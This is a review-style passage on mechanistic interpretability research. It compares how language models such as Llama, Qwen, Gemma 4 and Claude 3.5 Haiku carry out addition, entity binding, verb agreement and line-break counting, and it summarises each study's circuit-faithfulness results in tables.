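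The two studies are compatible because they restrict different parts of the network. Mamidanna and colleagues stopped the earlier tokens from exchanging information, which a word problem is likely to require. If Ana has nine apples and gives three away, the model has to connect "gives" with "three" and "apples" to know that it should subtract. The neuron study left attention and the first half of the network intact, so the model could read each format as usual. Most likely, the model extracts the numbers and the operation differently depending on the format, but then calculates the result with many of the same neurons. The neuron study did not test whether the attention heads that deliver the numbers are also shared across formats.

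### One task, several mechanisms

Most automatic searches for a circuit average the importance of each connection over all the examples of a task, so they return a single circuit even if the model handles different examples in different ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* demonstrates the problem by deliberately mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. An entity binding prompt describes which object is in which box and asks what one of the boxes contains. The table shows faithfulness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

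| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits are nearly useless for each other's task, but the circuit from the mixture does well on both. Only 28% of its connections appeared in both single-task circuits, while 55% appeared only in the one for entity binding and 15% only in the one for addition. Someone who saw only its high scores could easily mistake it for one mechanism.

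The researchers then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as indirect object identification (IOI) with three people instead of two, and found a circuit for each variant. They tested 136 pairs of variants across three models to see whether each variant's circuit worked on the other. They counted a failure only when the loss of faithfulness exceeded the statistical noise.

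| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The 86 one-way cases are ambiguous, because one variant may need everything the other needs and more. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but a circuit for adding two didn't work for three. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. None of them involved addition, but the researchers tested only five addition pairs, all in one model.

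IOI did worst, which supports Wang and colleagues' suspicion that each sentence template uses a slightly different circuit. In entity binding, the order of the objects mattered. A circuit that Qwen2.5-7B used for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

As a remedy, the researchers propose grouping the examples before searching for circuits. Their method puts two examples together if the same connections matter to both. For all seven pairs that failed in both directions, it mostly separated the two variants. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones, so the method can detect large differences but often misses smaller ones.

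### Whether a circuit recurs and belongs to its task

Li and Subramani, whose circuits of whole heads and MLP layers were barely specific to their tasks, also measured how much a circuit varies between examples of one task. They used 1,000 examples of each of six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, a simple question about colours, and easier and harder school science questions. For each example, they kept the 10% of units with the most influence on the answer, and they defined a task's circuit as the units kept in at least half of its examples. They estimated the effect of patching with two fast methods, integrated gradients and relevance patching. The table shows how much of a typical example's circuit the task's circuit covers, and how much more accuracy a task lost when they removed its own circuit instead of another task's.

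| Units and method | Share of an example's circuit covered | Extra loss from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLP layers, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Large units, such as whole MLP layers, recur in almost every example partly because they matter for almost every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole MLP layers. In the one model tested, sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons, rather than combining the strengths of neurons and large units as researchers might hope.

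The low figures for neurons can be reconciled with a core of arithmetic neurons shared by symbols, words and code. Each example's circuit contained a tenth of the model's neurons, so even 3.9% of a circuit is about 900 to 1,400 neurons. The two studies also selected neurons differently. The format study ranked them by their average effect, which can favour a neuron that matters greatly for some sums and not at all for others. If a model adds with many heuristics, it should have such neurons, because 46 + 38 and 21 + 17 satisfy different rules.

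Addition was an exception among the six tasks because no other task had parts as clearly its own. When Li and Subramani removed only the heads and MLP layers that addition's circuit did not share with another task's, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%. This helps research on addition, but it suggests that addition is a poor guide to how neatly models separate their other abilities.

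The choice of method also affects which circuit researchers find. The two methods' circuits of heads and MLP layers for the same task overlapped by only 23%, while the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. Researchers who compare circuits from different studies could therefore mistake a difference between methods for a difference between tasks.

### Calculation and grammar

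Connections between components separate tasks more clearly than whole components do. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) compared ten tasks in five models with up to eight billion parameters. For each task, they kept the 2.5% of connections with the greatest estimated effect, then measured how well this circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on the other nine tasks.

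They designed some tasks to separate the content of a prompt from what the model has to do with it. One asks for the value of "2 * 1 + 3", and another asks for the same calculation in words. A third only asks the model to write the expression out in words, without calculating anything. The grammar task requires a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet are". These are the faithfulness scores for Qwen3-8B:

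| Circuit found on | Calculating in digits | Calculating in words | Writing out an expression | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Calculating in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Writing out an expression | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The circuits for calculating in digits and in words are almost interchangeable, which agrees with the format study. The circuit for writing out an expression does worse on both calculations, even though one of them starts from exactly the same expressions. The task therefore seems to matter more than the symbols in the input.

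Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and linguistic circuits are largely separate. The table supports this better in one direction than the other. The calculation circuits do not reproduce verb agreement at all, but the agreement circuit scores 0.24 on calculation, two-fifths of the calculation circuit's own score. The researchers acknowledge that a few connections may serve many tasks.

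They also tested a step that people need for such calculations. Given "6 + 2 * 5", the model had to say which part to calculate first. The circuit for this step scored only 0.24 on calculation in Qwen3-8B. The researchers suggest that the model may use memorised results or heuristics instead of working out the order of operations as a separate step. This explanation is tentative, partly because they scored only the first token of the answer, the "2" in "2 * 5".

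Li and Subramani found so little separation between the circuits for different tasks, which were made up of heads and MLP layers, partly because they removed whole components. Removing an MLP layer that contributes to every task hurts performance on all of them. Kisako and colleagues instead kept a small set of connections and tested whether it was enough to perform the task. A circuit can fail that test on a new task even if it contains many of the parts that the task needs.

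### Models that are good and bad at arithmetic

If a mechanism matters for arithmetic, models that can't do arithmetic should lack it or use it badly. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) compared GPT-NeoX-20B with GPT-2 XL. When the numbers and their sum were below 100, GPT-NeoX-20B got 97% of additions right and GPT-2 XL got 8%. With numbers up to 520, they got 79% and 0%.

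The researchers applied the logit lens after every attention and MLP step. The readings after the two kinds of step were very different in GPT-NeoX-20B but looked much alike in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-NeoX-20B, the top prediction after some attention steps was a number from the question or the plus sign. The correct answer emerged gradually after MLP steps, as early as layer 26 for small sums and around layers 35 to 40 of 44 for larger ones.

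The pattern in GPT-NeoX-20B agrees with earlier results from GPT-J and Llama, in which attention moved the numbers and MLPs calculated the answer. This division of labour is among the findings that have carried over best. The comparison can't show that GPT-2 XL fails because it lacks this division, since the models also differ in size and training data. Zhou and colleagues studied a version of GPT-2 XL that had learned to add through fine-tuning, so applying the lens before and after such training would be a fairer test.

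A model's size is a poor guide to how well it does arithmetic. GPT-NeoX-20B got at most 12% of three-number problems right. The much smaller and newer Llama-3-8B got 99.4% of three-number additions right in tests by Mamidanna and colleagues.

### Counting characters in Claude

Researchers have also found mechanisms like those for addition in a task that isn't posed as arithmetic. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where each line ends in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails or court rulings. The model sees tokens instead of letters, so it can't see how long a line is.

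Suppose that lines hold at most 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word needs ten. The model should break the line, and it gets there in three steps:

1. **Counting:** attention heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters since the last line break. Roughly speaking, they count tokens, multiply by a typical length of four characters, and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter.
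2. **Comparing:** other heads, called boundary heads, compare this count with the width of earlier lines. Each responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line, so together they give a precise estimate of the space left.
3. **Deciding:** later parts of the model combine the space left with the length of the word it expects to write next, and favour a line break if the word won't fit.

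The model represents the count along a twisting, helix-like curve in a six-dimensional part of its state. To compare the count with the line width, a boundary head rotates one curve to line up with the other, with a small offset. Removing the six dimensions worsened predictions much more where a line break was due than elsewhere. Replacing the model's count with a different one changed whether the model broke the line.

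The same curve can also be described with simple rules. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Each looks like one of the range heuristics for addition, but together they trace the whole curve closely. The researchers treat the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. This supports the idea that the dispute about addition is partly about description, although the counting task doesn't show which description is better for addition.

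Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the mechanism is so clear because the model does this task so well, and that researchers should study tasks that come naturally to language models rather than ones that people find interesting. Their work also shows a danger of deciding in advance what to look for. They first tried probing and patching, with little success, and later realised they had been probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They found the right ones only after breaking the model's activity into features.

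### Counting characters in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same signal in models that anyone can download. The researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted the line breaks correctly. They also trained linear probes to read the character count at each layer, scored by R², where 1 is a perfect reading.

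| Model | Correct line breaks | Best probe R² | Layer of best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12% to 20%, depending on size | 0.36 (smallest version) | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 |

A probe can read the count in every model family, and in the stronger models the count lies along a similar smooth curve. But its location varies. In Claude, a probe could read the count almost perfectly after layer 1, while in the open models the best layer was never among the first two. Someone who knew only the Claude result would therefore know what to look for in the open models, but not which layers to look in.

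The comparison also shows that a readable count is not enough for a model to predict line breaks well. The two Pythia models represent the count about equally clearly, but the larger one predicts far more line breaks correctly. Size does not explain the differences between model families, since the largest GPT-2 did much worse than the smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suspects that the training data matter more. T-Tech did not test whether the models use the count or whether they have boundary heads, so its project reproduces only the first part of the mechanism.

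### The same number from text and from a picture

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied the newest models in these comparisons. They asked whether Gemma4-12B-it, which accepts both text and images, represents 52 the same way when it calculates 17 + 35 from text and 91 − 39 from a picture.

For each combination of format and operation, they used distributed alignment search to find 22 dimensions of the model's state, out of 3,840, that control the answer. When they copied the values of these dimensions from one question to another, the model usually wrote the answer to the first question. They then tested whether the dimensions found for one combination also worked for another. On their scale, 100% means that these dimensions work as well as the ones found for that other combination, and 0% means that they work no better than random ones.

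Dimensions borrowed between addition and subtraction in the same format scored 77.3%, while those borrowed between text and pictures for the same operation scored 53.2%. Rotating and rescaling the copied changes raised the text-picture score to 91.4%. Rotation alone gave 71.8%, and a random rotation failed. The model therefore arranges numbers from text and pictures in nearly the same pattern, but in different orientations and at different scales.

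A probe or an edit that works on text may fail on pictures even when the two representations have the same structure. A failed transfer therefore shows that something differs, but researchers need a further test to find out whether the mechanism does.

Juan and colleagues also found that Gemma 4 holds a whole two-digit answer before it writes the first digit. Nine of the 22 dimensions mainly determine the digit the model is about to write. In one test, the researchers took these nine from a question with the answer 52 and the other 13 from a question with the answer 57. The model still wrote 5 first, and its top prediction for the next digit was 7. In 77.6% of such tests, the top prediction for the next digit matched the answer to the question that supplied the 13 dimensions.

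The number helix carried over less well. The 11 most wave-like dimensions recovered 84% of the effect of copying the full set in Llama3.1-8B, but only 23% in Gemma 4. The researchers attribute this to a more distributed representation in modern multimodal models. Tokenisation may also contribute, because Gemma 4, unlike Llama, outputs numbers one digit at a time. The other main results, including the delayed effect on the second digit, also appeared in a second new model, Ministral-3-14B.

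### The distance to models now in use

None of the models in these experiments is among the most capable in use at the end of 2026. Most have fewer than ten billion parameters and date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-NeoX-20B is the largest whose size is public, but it came out in 2022. The only commercial model is Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 are recent but small, with 12 and 14 billion parameters. Li and Subramani's study illustrates this gap, since they used Claude Fable 5.1 to review their manuscript but analysed circuits only in models with up to four billion parameters.

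The arithmetic experiments also required an immediate answer, and Juan and colleagues switched off Gemma 4's thinking mode so that it couldn't write out any steps. But people often use current models with such reasoning switched on. A model that breaks 347 × 86 into smaller products may use the circuits described here for each product, but the order of the steps and any corrections then depend on the text it has written. To test whether a circuit matters in that setting, researchers would need to patch it in the middle of a worked solution and check whether the model corrects the resulting error.
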